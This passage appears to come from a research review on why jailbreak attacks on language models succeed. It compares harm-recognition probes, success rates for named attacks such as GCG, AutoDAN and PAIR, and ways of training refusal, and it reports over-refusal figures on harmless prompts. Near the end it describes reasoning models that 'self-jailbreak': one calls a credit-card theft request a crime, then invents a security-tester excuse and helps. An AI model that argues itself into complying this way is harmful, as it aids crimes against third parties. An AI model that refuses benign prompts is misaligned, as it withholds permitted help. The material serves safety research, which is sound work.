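*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that the model represents successful attacks as less harmful than failed ones. If jailbreaks mostly broke the link between recognizing harm and refusing, and left recognition intact, the model should represent both as about equally harmful.

The team trained a classifier to score how harmful a prompt is from the attention patterns of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each presented both plainly and inside a jailbreak template. With plain requests, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 93.6% of the time. With templates, this fell to 80.3%, and the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 5% to 27%.

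Among the 100 harmful requests in templates, a randomly chosen successful attack scored above a randomly chosen failed one 22.0% of the time (95% interval 10.9% to 34.3%). A score unrelated to success would give 50%. When Luo and colleagues set a threshold that flagged about 6% of harmless requests, it flagged 42.5% of the failed attacks and 14.8% of the successful ones (4 of 27). By that standard, the model failed to recognise most of the successful attacks as harmful, which favours the data explanation.

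The pattern varied across seven stronger attacks. The last two columns of the table give the chance that a successful attack looks more harmful than a failed one. Each column uses a different judge to decide which attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Harmful answers before and after (Llama Guard 3) | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N resampling | 10%, 94% | 35% | 54% |
| Many-shot | 10%, 18% | 48% | 49% |
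| GCG suffixes | 11%, 17% | 19% | 26% |
| AutoDAN | 5%, 34% | 20% | 24% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 2%, 38% | 28% | 51% |
| PAIR | 5%, 52% | 48% | 43% |
| TAP | 2%, 16% | 31% | 21% |

GCG and AutoDAN succeeded mainly where the harm score was low, according to both judges. For many-shot attacks, the score was almost unrelated to success, which is more consistent with the model recognizing the harm but failing to refuse. The judges' ratings differed on much else, including PAIR, which succeeded on 52% of requests according to Llama Guard 3 but on 7% according to Qwen3.

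These results are compatible with those of Zhao, Huang and colleagues, because a signal can be high on average and still be lower when attacks succeed. Suppose harmless prompts score 0.1, failed role-play attacks 0.9 and successful ones 0.7. The harm signal is present in both kinds of attack, but weaker in the successful ones. It may then be too weak to trigger refusal, in which case recognition and the link to refusal have each partly failed.

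Recognition does not seem to explain everything, however. Treating a lower harm score as a sign of success would rank successes above failures 78% of the time. A second classifier, trained on the same internal features to predict success directly, ranked them correctly 93.0% of the time. The activations therefore contain information the harm score misses about whether the model will comply. The second classifier's figure was lower with Qwen3's labels, at 88.3%, and all these figures are based on a small number of successes.

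The same team found that the harm score had been detecting the encoding rather than the harm, a measurement error that matters for encoding attacks. When they encoded only the harmful requests, the score separated them from harmless ones 85% to 89% of the time. That fell to between 50% and 52%, no better than guessing, when they encoded the harmless requests too.

### Whether the objective decides which step fails

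A more direct approach is to change how a model learns and see which step fails. In *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) trained safe versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests. One method used SFT on harmful answers, while the other used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's own harmful answers.

SFT and reinforcement learning both made the models comply with almost all harmful requests, but only the models trained with reinforcement learning could still explicitly identify those requests as harmful and say that a safe assistant should refuse them. These models also mostly stopped complying when a prompt told them to reflect on safety first.

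SFT badly damaged the models in general, which may be why the SFT models failed the questionnaire about harm while those trained with reinforcement learning still recognized it. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71.3% to 9.1% for Qwen and from 84.6% to 0.7% for Llama after SFT, whereas reinforcement learning lowered it by at most about three points. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, who measured activations instead of asking the model, found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal harm signal. SFT and reinforcement learning also used different training answers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the objective.

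### Three ways of training refusal

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) trains three base models to refuse, using ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that reason about safety before deciding, and the preference method ORPO, and compares the resulting models' internals. The next table gives success rates for 2,000 WildJailbreak attacks and for a second set of 60 harmful requests, each sent directly and in six kinds of jailbreak. The last column covers the 250 harmless but alarming prompts in XSTest.

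| Model and training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, 60 requests in 7 forms | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
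| Qwen3 8B, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO gave all three models the best resistance to attacks. The ORPO versions also refused fewer harmless prompts than the SFT versions, so a general readiness to refuse does not explain their advantage. The training data differed between methods, although the paper describes the data as fixed and attributes the differences in results to the objective. Both forms of SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO used a different set of 11,179 prompts, apparently all from a safety dataset, and its data included rejected answers. The reasoning version of SFT kept the ordinary log loss but added chains of reasoning written by GPT-4o to the data.

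In all three models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from SFT with reasoning. Changing the loss, along with some of the data, therefore altered the direction less than changing only the text of the answers. This is better evidence for the influence of the data than of the objective. Timing may also explain part of the difference, since the researchers measured the direction in the prompt, and a model that reasons first has less need to determine whether to refuse at that point.

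The team looked for the components responsible for refusal by copying activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts and measuring how much each copy changed the model's tendency to refuse. In Llama, the strongest effect after SFT came from an attention head that suppressed refusal. After SFT with reasoning, it came from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each token separately. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs had the strongest effects under all three methods.

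The result for Qwen suggests the pretrained network limits how later training can build refusal. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) gives more direct evidence from small models trained on artificial copying tasks. When researchers taught these models to refuse one task, refusal relied on the components that had mattered most for the tasks at the end of pretraining.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem link these circuits to particular attacks. SFT left Llama and Gemma especially vulnerable to role play and similar framings, and they attribute this to the models' reliance on attention heads that respond to wording. Qwen resisted those attacks better but remained vulnerable to encodings. The explanation doesn't fit Gemma well. The paper describes Gemma's circuits as evenly spread after both SFT and ORPO, yet attacks on the 60 requests succeeded 31.0% of the time after SFT and never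 after ORPO.

The evidence by attack type is also limited. With 60 prompts per type, a measured rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. For Qwen after ORPO, the overall rate of 3.8% is 16 successes. Even if all 16 came from the two encoding attacks, those attacks would have worked on only 13% of their 120 prompts.

A steering experiment gives more direct evidence about which step fails. The team strengthened the refusal direction either in the layers where it was largest, which they associate with recognising harm, or in the layers with the most causal influence on refusal. On Gemma trained with reasoning, the first intervention lowered attack success by 18.8 points and the second by 5.8. On Qwen after SFT, they lowered it by 28.2 and 10.8 points. If the labels are right, the later step, from recognising harm to refusing, still worked when it received a strong enough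 signal. But the labels depend on the size of a direction that mixes harm with refusal, and steering Qwen in the earlier layers also ruined its performance on general knowledge questions.

### Reasoning models that argue themselves into complying

Some models comply with requests they have just described as harmful. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied models that other developers had trained to reason about mathematics, code and similar subjects. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards, they gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95%, with no attack in the prompt.

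The written reasoning often shows how this happened. When one model was asked how to steal customers' credit card details, it wrote that this was a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional testing defences, and then it helped. Other models wrote that a request was hypothetical or meant for a story. Reasoning of this kind appeared in only about 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

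The models could still recognise harmful requests after the training. When asked to classify the same requests, they labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model's reasoning also included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal.

The internal measurements suggest that the model's recognition of harm then weakened as it reasoned. Yong and Bach tracked one direction for compliance and another for perceived harm in s1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples. The fine-tuning had made the model much more inclined to comply from the start. When its reasoning included a made-up innocent explanation, perceived harm fell and the inclination to comply rose further. Strengthening the perceived-harm direction just after such a sentence brought refusals back, so the signal could still affect refusal to some extent.

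These models identified requests as harmful but still complied, which points to the objective under a simple reading of the recognition test. However, the problem appeared after SFT, after reinforcement learning and after a combination of the two. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data of s1.1-7B raised its refusal rate above 95% and preserved its reasoning ability. The model could already identify harmful requests, and the added examples taught it how to respond to them.
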